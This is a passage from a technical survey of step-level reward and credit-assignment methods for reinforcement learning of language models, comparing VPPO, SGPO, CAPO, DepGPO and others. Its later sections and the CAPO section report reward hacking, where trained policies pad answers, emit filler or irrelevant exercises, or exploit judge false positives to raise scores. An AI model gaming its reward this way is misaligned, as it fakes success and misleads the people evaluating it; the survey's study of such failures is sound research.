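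VPPO scores 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation is a better comparison because VPPO drops it too, and VPPO leads that version by 1.0 to 1.5 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, most of that lead comes from a single contest, where VPPO scored 12.9% and this version of GRPO scored 6.7%. Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, which suggests that the position of the first error is a more useful signal than the raw scores.

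Changing $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 made almost no difference on the 4-billion-parameter base model, but raising it to 0.9 reduced accuracy to 33.0%, below GRPO's. The floor helped Qwen3-4B, which already had instruction training, and hurt both base models. The table uses the better setting for each model.

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. On two AIME exams with $K = 128$, VPPO scored 53.4%, 59.9% and 70.6% on the three models, compared with 49.9%, 53.3% and 68.1% for GRPO. But on Qwen3-4B, VPPO scored slightly lower than GRPO at $K = 8$ and $K = 16$.

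VPPO may improve Pass@K by preserving approaches that GRPO would discourage. In one example, the model had to find the limit of $(e^x - \cos x - x)/x^2$ as $x$ approaches 0. A correct answer differentiated the top and bottom of the fraction twice. A failed answer correctly expanded $e^x$ and $\cos x$ as series, but combined the terms wrongly and got 3/2 instead of 1. GRPO would make the whole series approach less likely, while VPPO can reinforce the expansions and penalise only the text from the mistake onwards.

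### SGPO gives partly correct answers a graded reward

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, also locate the first error but turn its position into one reward for the whole answer. Their method, SGPO, shows a language model the failed answer and a reference solution and asks it to find the first error. If $p$ is the share of steps before that error, the reward is

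$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(p - \gamma))}$$

The paper gives the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as 10 and 0.5 but doesn't make clear which is which. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a failed answer gets a reward of 0.05 if its first error comes after 20% of the steps and 0.73 if it comes after 60%. In a group of those two answers, standardising the rewards gives every token of the first answer an advantage of −1 and every token of the second +1, so SGPO also reinforces the second answer's wrong steps.

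SGPO limits this risk by using the graded reward only in groups where every answer fails, and only for the first three of 12 passes through the training data. These restrictions also keep the increase in total training time to at most about 2.5%.

On nine mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 63.7% with GRPO and, in the best-tuned runs, between 64.9% and 66.2% with SGPO, depending on the judge. Four repeated SGPO runs with one of the weaker judges averaged 64.6%, or 65.2% when several of the judge's verdicts were combined by vote. On four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, SGPO beat GRPO by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Within 16 attempts per problem, across five of the benchmarks, SGPO solved ten problems that GRPO missed, while GRPO solved one that SGPO missed.

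Another experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on groups in which every answer had failed. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, a slightly larger gain than from training on correct answers alone. Some of the useful failed answers in SGPO's main runs contained sound reasoning but reached the length limit. Chen and colleagues report that the method helps less when answers go wrong early or the judge is noisy.

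Liu and colleagues tested the same reward and found that it beat GRPO on Qwen3-4B but not on either base model. They used settings that the SGPO team had emailed them, equivalent to $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 2$. These settings give every failed answer a reward below 0.0001, so in a group that also contains a correct answer, the rewards are nearly the same as GRPO's.

### CAPO marks every wrong step

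CAPO looks for all the wrong steps, in correct answers as well as failed ones. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, give a language model of 70 or 72 billion parameters the question, the known answer and the numbered steps, and it lists the wrong ones in a single pass. It does this four times, and a step counts as wrong if all four critiques list it or, under an alternative rule, if at least half do. With $R$ as the outcome reward, each token gets

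$$R_t = 2R - \mathbf{1}[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

Each token in a correct answer therefore gets +2 if its step is sound and +1 if its step is wrong. In a failed answer, the rewards are 0 and −1. CAPO then standardises these rewards over all the tokens in the group. In the example with four 100-token answers, if everything after the failed answers' correct prefixes is wrong, each token gets about +1.63 in the correct answer, almost exactly 0 in the prefixes and about −0.82 in the wrong text.

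Unlike VPPO, CAPO can avoid penalizing correct steps that come after an error. Its judge is instructed not to mark a step wrong just because it uses an earlier wrong result. In the ticket problem, a model that miscalculates 48 − 8 as 42 and then correctly divides 42 by 4 would lose credit only for the subtraction.

With the better voting rule for each model, CAPO averaged 37.0% accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.5% for GRPO. On three smaller models, it beat GRPO by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points. GRPO was a weak baseline on the 7-billion-parameter model, which had averaged 34.7% before reinforcement learning. CAPO's gain over GRPO on that model came entirely from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 31.2% to 34.8%, while accuracy on general reasoning fell from 41.0% to 40.8%.

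A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% on three mathematics benchmarks when trained with a penalty of 1, but only 26.2% with a penalty of 5. With the larger penalty, the model learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps instead of solving more problems, so its answers grew longer and the average reward per token rose.

### InT supplies a better next step

In intervention training (InT), the model compares its own failed answer with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes a single replacement step. This correction gives the model something to write instead of the error, which a penalty alone doesn't provide. Yang and colleagues tested these corrections on the 334 hard problems by sampling 32 continuations from each starting point.

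| Text given to the model | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Question and correct prefix | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same, plus the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct prefix and a correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| Correct prefix and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

Removing the wrong step barely helped, which suggests that the model was unlikely to choose a good alternative. Most of the benefit came from information in the reference solution. The team discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but the remaining corrections could still reveal the key idea.

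InT then fine-tunes the model to reproduce the correct prefix and the correction before applying ordinary GRPO. On a separate set of 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202. Leaving out the prefix reduced that to 162, because the model wrote different openings that the corrections didn't fit. Training on the successful continuation as well reduced it to 111. Yang and colleagues think copying whole solutions leaves the model less room to explore.

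After 400 GRPO updates, InT averaged 34.9% on four difficult benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 25.1% for the untrained model. The paper reports a wider gap, 33.7% against 28.3%, because its average also includes the reward on the training problems, where InT did much better. On 40 olympiad-level problems, the paper highlights InT's gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model, but GRPO alone gained 11.8. Fine-tuning on the full reference solutions before GRPO left the model at 21.2%, below its starting point, so using the same solutions to produce short corrections worked much better.

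### Lazy likelihood displacement

Penalising a failed answer can also make similar correct answers less likely. This is lazy likelihood displacement, in which the probability of a correct answer stays flat or falls during training that should raise it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, extend an earlier finding about ordinary text generation to agents that use a search engine. For a correct answer $y$ to question $x$, displacement occurs when

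$$\ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, zero or a negative number.

Two conditions make displacement likely. First, the model gives the failed answers a low probability. The gradient on a token's logit has a strength of one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for a token with a 1% probability but only 0.10 for one with a 90% probability. Second, the failed answers resemble the correct ones in the model's internal representations, so an update against one also affects the other. Displacement can therefore affect correct text that is merely similar to the failed answers, as well as openings that the answers share word for word.

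Search agents often meet both conditions. In a 3-billion-parameter model, about 60% of failed answers at update 140 began with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a correct answer. GRPO was therefore penalising many good searches because of what came after them. Search results also introduce text that the model would not have written itself, which lowers the probability of what it writes next.

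At first, the probability of correct answers stayed flat while reward rose. Between about updates 60 and 120, that probability fell slowly while reward kept rising. It then dropped sharply, gradients surged and training collapsed. Deng and colleagues also applied a single GRPO update to saved versions of the model. For versions saved between updates 120 and 140, this lowered the probability of correct answers on more than half of the questions tested.

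Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes an answer with a positive or zero advantage less likely. If $d_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}} - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}$ is the fall in log-probability at token $k$, each turn contributes

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, d_k)$$

The LLDS penalty applies only if the turn as a whole has become less likely, and it counts only the tokens whose probability fell. It doesn't require a step judge. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, the share of exactly matching answers on a 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.350 with GRPO to 0.480 with LLDS. On a 3-billion-parameter base model, it rose from 0.312 to 0.360. Weakening the penalty on the final-answer tokens encouraged more searching and raised the 3-billion-parameter result to 0.440. The GRPO figures are published results from the best checkpoint before collapse.

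In the team's runs, GRPO collapsed within 300 updates on all four models, and LLDS prevented the collapse. A very small penalty only delayed it, from about update 200 to 220. These results fit the proposed cause but don't prove it, because LLDS also limits how far each update can move the model. LLDS protects correct answers but not the good searches in failed ones. VPPO's prefix reward would credit those searches directly if a judge could reliably recognise them.

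### Recovery, exploration and padding

An answer can still be useful after its first error. Suppose a model makes a slip in step 3, notices and fixes it in step 5, and then fails because of a different mistake in step 9. VPPO would penalise everything from step 3 onwards, including the correction. CAPO would penalise the slip but not the correction, and it would penalise the slip even if the answer ended correctly. If the other answers in the group are correct and contain no slips, the slip gets a negative advantage, which could discourage the model from trying ideas it can check and repair.

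A PRM that reads only the text so far can also mark the wrong step as the first error, such as a guess that is later abandoned or the false assumption that opens a proof by contradiction. SGPO's judge is less prone to this error because it reads the whole answer. VPPO's experiments used numbered steps and a limit of 4,096 tokens, which leaves less room for backtracking than modern reasoning models often have.

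A correct prefix can also make no progress toward a solution. VPPO rewards a correct restatement of the question as much as a key insight if both come before the error. SGPO's reward depends on the share of correct steps, so padding an answer with restatements raises it. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an answer with two correct steps out of five gets a reward of 0.27. Adding four correct restatements at the start makes that six out of nine and raises the reward to 0.84.

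## How errors in step signals distort or destabilise training

Every step judge makes mistakes, and their effect on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors average out over enough samples, because a step that is mislabelled in one answer is usually labelled correctly in the next. Systematic errors remain however many samples are drawn, so a judge that approves every confident-sounding step will make such steps more common, whether or not they are correct.

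*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested both kinds of error in checkers that grade whole answers. Moderate random noise delayed training but did not significantly affect the final result. Rejecting correct answers because of their format also caused only a delay, since the model first unlearned the format and then received valid rewards. Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about update 50. Training then stalled because almost every answer earned a reward, which left the model little to learn from. False positives tied to the word "Certainly" also made training level off early, and those tied to "python" made it collapse to near-zero reward.

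A systematic error does this much harm only if the model can exploit it. One error pattern in the same experiments was almost impossible to exploit and only delayed training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly found that training with weak test suites did not, on average, make wrongly accepted programs more common. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks identifiable in advance, which a low average error rate can hide.

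### Why half of the flagged steps can be sound

Suppose 10% of a model's steps are wrong, and a judge correctly labels 90% of both the wrong and the sound steps. In 100 steps, it flags nine of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 sound ones, so half of the steps it flags are sound. Its approvals are much more reliable, since 81 of the 82 steps it passes are sound.

As the model improves and makes fewer wrong steps, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If 2% of steps are wrong, about 84% of the same judge's flags are false. Real judges can be worse than this hypothetical one. At the rates Song and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on PRMBench, 73% of its flags would be false if 10% of steps were wrong.

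Judging errors accumulate over long answers. A judge that is 90% accurate on each step misjudges an average of two steps in a 20-step answer. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. Methods that look for the first error are especially vulnerable. Under the same assumption, if the eleventh step is the first wrong one, the judge flags an earlier, sound step 65% of the time and finds the true error only 31% of the time.

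Even so, these flags push training in the right direction on average. With a fixed penalty for each flag, a wrong step is nine times as likely to be penalised as a sound one. But sound steps are nine times as common, so half of all penalties fall on valid reasoning, and it takes many samples for that noise to average out.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out what random errors do when they affect the reward for a whole answer. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer gets a reward of 1, and $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct answer gets 0. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ the observed one, then

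$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

Error rates of $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ shrink the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, 70% of the gap remains.

Reward errors multiply the expected gradient in Dr. GRPO by $J$, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its expected gradient is multiplied by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. Errors therefore weaken GRPO's gradient more on hard questions. If both error rates are 0.1, GRPO keeps 80% of the expected gradient on a question that the model solves half the time, but only 50% on one that it solves 5% of the time.

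El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that noise leads to a worse final policy, however long training runs. The reason is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which stays at full strength while the reward signal weakens. Training settles where the two balance, at a success rate $p$ that satisfies

$$p = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\right)\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \rho^+ + Jp$$

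where $p_0$ is the starting model's success rate and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, leaving out a small stabilising constant.

The theorem depends on that penalty, which many recipes leave out. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training without it and finds that the final outcome depends only on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, accuracy still rises to 1, though more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy falls to 0. Even with the penalty, noise can reduce the final success rate very little. El Mansouri and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$. For a question that the starting model solves 10% of the time, the formula then gives a final success rate above 99.9% even with their heaviest noise, at error rates of 0.4 and 0.5. The large drops in performance they measured must therefore come mainly from slower or noisier learning over a limited run.

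Their correction replaces each observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

If the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.2, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to about 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to about −0.14. Averaged over the noise, a correct answer then receives 1 and a wrong one receives 0. GRPO needs a second change because standardising the rewards would cancel this correction. Instead, it divides by an estimate of the true standard deviation, calculated by subtracting the variance that the noise adds.

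The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems, in percent, for Dr. GRPO with artificial noise.

| Model | Error rates $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | No noise | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

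Removing bias probably explains only part of these gains. In the third row, the corrected run beats the run without noise, which removing bias cannot explain. For Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the shift in the correction, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all questions, so $1/J$ is a single constant, about 1.43 in the first row. AdamW largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient, so the main remaining effect is a weaker drift penalty relative to the reward. An uncorrected run with a lower penalty would be a useful control.

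Some of the differences may be due to chance. One version of GRPO in the tests corrected the rewards and then standardised them as usual, which by the paper's algebra gives the same advantages as uncorrected GRPO. Yet with one reward model it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for uncorrected GRPO, so equivalent runs can apparently differ by nearly four points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also corrected for errors in real reward models. To estimate the error rates, they changed numbers in half of a set of correct solutions and counted the reward model's mistakes. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of the altered solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. A reward model for code accepted 53% of faulty programs, and the correction added 1.5 points for one language model and 0.1 for the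 other. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the error rates during training could be higher than these estimates.

### When the noise is in the steps

The same formula removes the bias from a single step label if one knows the judge's error rates. But the noise no longer affects all tokens of an answer equally, so it can change the direction of the update as well as its size.

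Suppose a judge passes 95% of sound planning steps but only 75% of sound calculations. A correction that uses its average error rate leaves the 20-point gap in place, so training favours planning over equally sound calculation. Correcting the gap requires separate error rates for each kind of step. The rates can also differ between early and late steps. One misread premise can cause several judging errors in the same answer, so the errors may not average out within that answer.

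Whether correcting each label removes the bias from the combined result also depends on how the labels are combined. If they are summed or averaged, it does. Noise still accumulates in the sum, however. With both error rates at 0.1, the corrected total for a 20-step answer has a standard deviation of about 1.7 steps. Taking the minimum or finding the first error isn't linear in the labels, so correcting them one by one does not remove the bias.

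In an extreme case, an answer earns a reward only if the judge approves every step. With the 90% judge, a fully sound 20-step answer passes 12% of the time, and an answer with one wrong step passes 1.4% of the time. The gap is about 11 percentage points, compared with 80 for a single step.

### How a small standard deviation magnifies noise

As the PASS example showed, standardising can make a tiny difference in scores count as much as a large one. If seven scores in a group of eight are equal and the eighth is higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, whether it is 1 against 0 or 0.81 against 0.80. If the eighth is lower, its advantage is −2.65.

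False positives are a particular problem on questions that the model can't solve. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one false positive. The group should then produce no update, but it produces one made entirely of noise. When there is exactly one false positive, its advantage is +2.65 with standardisation and +0.88 without it.

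An outlier on a wider scale can instead obscure real differences. Suppose a judge should give four answers a 6 and four a 7, but gives one of the better answers a 1. The correct scores would give the 6s an advantage of −1 and the 7s +1. The 1 lowers the mean and nearly quadruples the standard deviation, so the three remaining 7s get +0.67 and the 6s get +0.13, which means training now also reinforces the weaker answers.

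Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how inconsistent a judge model's scores can be. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and repeated this 16 times. The median agreement between the repeated rankings was 0.614 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training.

Their method, ODRPO, turns each score into a series of yes-or-no results, one for each threshold from 1 to 10, and standardises each threshold separately. Its weighted versions also emphasise higher thresholds and those that split the group most evenly. Before a final normalisation over the batch, one of these weightings puts the 6s in the example slightly below zero and the 7s well above it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 0.469 with GRPO to 0.475 or 0.481 with ODRPO, depending on the weighting.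 ODRPO scores whole responses, but the same kind of distortion can affect any graded step score that is standardised within a group during training.

### AdaStep's weight for local credit

GiGPO compares the returns that follow different actions from the same state, but those returns also depend on luck and later decisions. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an online shop, where two runs correctly select the same flavour of snack on the same page. One finishes in 8 steps, and the other visits more pages before succeeding in 23. GiGPO gives the identical click an advantage of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

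AdaStep reduces the weight of local credit where returns vary for reasons other than the action. The true credit of action $a$ in a given state is its advantage, $A^* = Q(a) - V$. GiGPO's estimate $\hat A$, before any standardisation, is one observed return $R$ minus the group mean. AdaStep looks for the weight $w$ that brings $w\hat A$ closest to $A^*$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\hat A - A^*)^2\big] = w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A^2] - 2w\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A A^*] + \mathbb{E}[A^{*2}]$$

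Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat A A^*]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat A^2]}$$

This still contains the unknown $A^*$. If the group consists of $N$ independent visits to the state, the numerator equals $\frac{N-1}{N}\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(a)]$ and the denominator equals $\frac{N-1}{N}\mathrm{Var}(R)$. The common factor appears because the group mean includes the return it is compared with, and it cancels. The variance of the returns is the variance between actions plus the average variance within an action, so

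$$w^* = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The weight is the share of the variance in returns that comes from the choice of action. Suppose the policy takes action A on two visits, with returns of 0.8 and 0.6, and action B on two others, with returns of 0.4 and 0.2. The total variance is 0.05 and the variance within each action is 0.01, so the weight is 0.8. If A had returned 0.8 and 0.2, and B 0.6 and 0.4, both actions would have the same average return and the weight would be zero.

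AdaStep multiplies the local advantage by this weight and adds the result to the usual advantage of the whole trajectory. In the shopping example, the two clicks get combined advantages of +1.07 and +0.35. However, AdaStep cannot remove errors in the trajectory's advantage. In a household task that requires cooling a pot, washing the pot is useless, but in a run that later succeeds, AdaStep still gives that step +0.86, compared with +4.13 from GiGPO.

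Small groups also make the estimated weight too high. If the action has no effect, the true weight is zero, but the estimate averages $(K-1)/(N-1)$ for $K$ actions and $N$ visits. With two actions and four visits, that is one third. AdaStep computes the weight only if the group has at least two actions and each action appears at least twice. Otherwise it uses a weight of 1, so local credit counts fully where there is the least data. This goes against the logic of the derivation, but it worked best in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. Success in the online shop was 82.4% with a default weight of 1, compared with 80.1% for a default of 0 and 77.0% for the average of the computed weights.

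Wang and colleagues compared AdaStep with GiGPO on simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, online shopping tasks from WebShop, and eight simple text-based science tasks from ScienceWorld. The table shows the gain in success rate in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
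| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.0 | +4.8 | +0.5 |

AdaStep's average was higher in all nine comparisons, but the standard deviation between runs was often one to four points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The largest gain was on the smallest model, which rose from 20.6% to 29.9%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep reached 97.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 92.7% for GiGPO and 80.5% for GRPO. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, AdaStep and HGPO scored about the same, at 93.3% and 93.2%.

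Wang and colleagues tested the explanation for these gains separately, using 3,666 groups of WebShop returns. They computed credit from half of the data and compared it with average returns in the other half. AdaStep's squared error was 34% lower than GiGPO's, which supports the explanation. The weight adds only about 1% to the time spent computing credit.

### GACA's gate

GACA, the method that *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes, also varies the weight of local credit, but it looks at how surprising the model's response was instead of how the returns varied. It averages the negative log-probability of the response's tokens and divides by the average for the whole trajectory. If $c_t$ is the result for turn $t$, the advantage is

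$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

where $A^E$ is the trajectory's advantage and $A^S_t$ the local one. A response of average surprise gets a local weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising relies on local credit alone. The idea is that surprising responses tend to occur where the model is choosing between different actions, so the choice may matter more. In a sample of 64 states, two fresh responses disagreed about the action 17.9% of the time at high-scoring turns and 10.4% at low-scoring ones.

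Surprise does not measure how reliable the local estimate is. A response can be surprising because of its wording, and even a real choice can have very noisy returns. AdaStep would give a choice with such noisy returns little local weight, while GACA might give it the maximum.

GACA reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores among the turns of each trajectory lowered success to 88.5%, so the result depends on which turns get the higher weights. These figures come from one training run per setting, at the checkpoint that did best on the 128 evaluation tasks. The lead over the fixed mixture is about five tasks, and a second run might change it.

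### DepGPO's step factors

Agents that work in a computer terminal rarely revisit exactly the same state, so comparing returns from shared states helps little. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead trace which commands affected the files and other resources that the final check inspects. Their method, DepGPO, credits a command that writes to files with the share of its lines that reach those resources, directly or through later commands. A command that only reads gets part of the credit given to the writes it informed.

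The credits of the commands in a step add up to $q_t$, and DepGPO turns these into factors with a mean of one:

$$f_t = \frac{q_t - \min(q)}{\mathrm{mean}\big(q - \min(q)\big)}$$

If four steps have credits of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, their factors are 0, 1, 2 and 1. DepGPO adjusts these factors further to keep their average over all tokens at one, then multiplies the trajectory's advantage by them. The factors can therefore move credit between steps but cannot change the advantage's sign or average size.

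This normalisation can magnify small differences too. Credits of 0.9, 1 and 1 become factors of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so a step that is almost fully relevant gets no credit. Because the factors measure relevance rather than correctness, a correct command that shaped the checked file can also get the largest penalty in a failed run, whereas FaithRL is designed to spare it.

Li and colleagues trained models of 9 and 27 billion parameters on two sets of tasks, starting from models already fine-tuned on terminal work. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 9-billion-parameter model trained on the first set solved 25.2% of tasks with DepGPO and 11.1% with GRPO. The starting model solved 15.3%, so GRPO made it worse, and that decline accounts for about four of the 14 points between the two methods. The 27-billion-parameter model reached 37.8% with DepGPO and 25.1% with GRPO. When DepGPO credited all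 writes, whether or not they reached the checked resources, the smaller model's score fell to 18.7%.

The training curves of the 9-billion-parameter runs show how differently the methods behaved:

| Method | Reward | Entropy | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rose, then lost much of the gain | Rose substantially late in training | Near zero late in training |
| GiGPO | Fell earlier and stayed low | Rose briefly, then dropped sharply | Near zero late in training |
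| DepGPO | Fluctuated but stayed higher | Comparatively stable | Stayed above zero |

GRPO's gradient norm, which measures the size of an update, was exactly zero on 43 of the last 45 updates. The runs had no drift penalty or entropy bonus, so the most likely cause is that all eight attempts at each of the four tasks in a batch had the same outcome, leaving every advantage at zero. Since reward had fallen, most attempts were probably failures. DepGPO only scales advantages, so it could not have restarted training from that state either. It may have avoided the state by giving irrelevant commands less of the signal, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the curves do not prove that credit assignment was the only cause.

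### Warning signs during training

A single curve is often ambiguous. For example, the gradient can be near zero because the model solves every question in the batch or because it solves none of them, and only the reward distinguishes the two cases. The table combines the signs from these experiments with those from the collapses described earlier.

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Reward approaches its maximum while accuracy under a trusted check stays flat | The checker accepts almost everything, so little signal remains |
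| Step scores rise while the share of correct answers falls | The model is exploiting a systematic error, as in PURE's runs without answer checks |
| Reward falls and the gradient norm approaches zero | Whole groups fail, so their advantages are zero |
| Entropy drops sharply | The model has narrowed to a few behaviours, and its answers to a question become too alike to compare |
| Entropy rises late while reward falls | The model's output is becoming less controlled |
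| Gradient norm surges | A few unlikely tokens or very large advantages may dominate the update |
| Correct answers become less likely while reward still rises | Penalties on similar failed answers are spilling over, as in the search agents |
| The number of steps per answer changes quickly | The rule for combining step scores may reward padding or merging steps |

Most of these signs appear only after training has begun to go wrong. People can catch the judge's errors earlier by checking samples of the steps it flags and the steps it passes. They need to repeat the check during the run because the share of its flags that are false rises as wrong steps become rarer, even if the judge stays the same.

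## How policies learn to please the step judge, and how answer checks limit it

A policy trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied this in openly available PRMs. They edited finished solutions to see how the scores changed, then trained a model on the scores.

### Changes of style and errors of logic

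The team took solutions from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o alter the text in eight ways, and measured how much each change moved the PRM's score (from 0 to 1). Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed the question but not the solution, or inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning. The table shows the average score change for six of the edits.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
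|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored changes of wording, but they often gave high scores to solutions that no longer matched the question. The paper describes Skywork as better at detecting a swapped question, although these averages favour the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose scores responded sharply to changed numbers and to many of the false assumptions. Skywork's scores may have responded weakly to assumptions partly because they estimate the chance of success, which an assumption need not lower if it leaves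 the calculation intact. Gradient-based tests in the same paper showed that an optimiser can greatly inflate some PRMs' scores for flawed solutions.

### Training on the judge's scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME math competition (AIME24), with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%.

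The policy trained on Skywork's scores learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning, while the one trained on Qwen's learned to answer with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The team used the lowest step score as the Qwen reward. Cheng and colleagues also got near-empty replies from this choice of reward when they trained PURE without answer checks.

To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team rephrased the trained model's answers to the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. Average scores were 0.246 for the untrained model's answers, 0.641 for the trained model's and 0.472 for the rephrased ones. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from better reasoning or from features that survive rephrasing, such as a more orderly layout. In the editing test, rephrasing had barely changed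 the larger Skywork PRM's scores, but those solutions came from models that had not trained on them. Testing a PRM on such solutions can miss a preference that a policy later finds by trial and error.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model would solve very few AIME problems in any case, and one problem out of 30 is already 3.3%. The Skywork run shows that the reward can rise steeply without more correct answers, but the model's accuracy started too low to fall much.

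An experiment in *PAPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on scores from a prompted judge, which was given the reference solution as well as the model's answer. Accuracy on olympiad-level problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. The answers then grew much longer. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward rose to its maximum.

By update 1,000, this model had learned to write filler. One problem asked for all positive integers $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. In each of three samples, the model began sensibly, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2. The correct answer to the original problem is 1, and a model trained on answer checks found it all three times. The vector exercise was short, tidy and correct, and the judge apparently gave it credit despite its irrelevance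 to the problem.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a milder case. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model split simple operations into needless sub-steps to raise that score. This gave the lowest accuracy of the four rewards compared.

### Why a fixed judge becomes less reliable

A PRM learns from solutions that particular models wrote before the new training run began, and its benchmark accuracy measures how well it judges similar text. As training proceeds, the policy's outputs gradually become less like that text. Each update favours the highest-scoring answers, including those the PRM scores too highly, so the policy increasingly produces answers that the PRM overrates.

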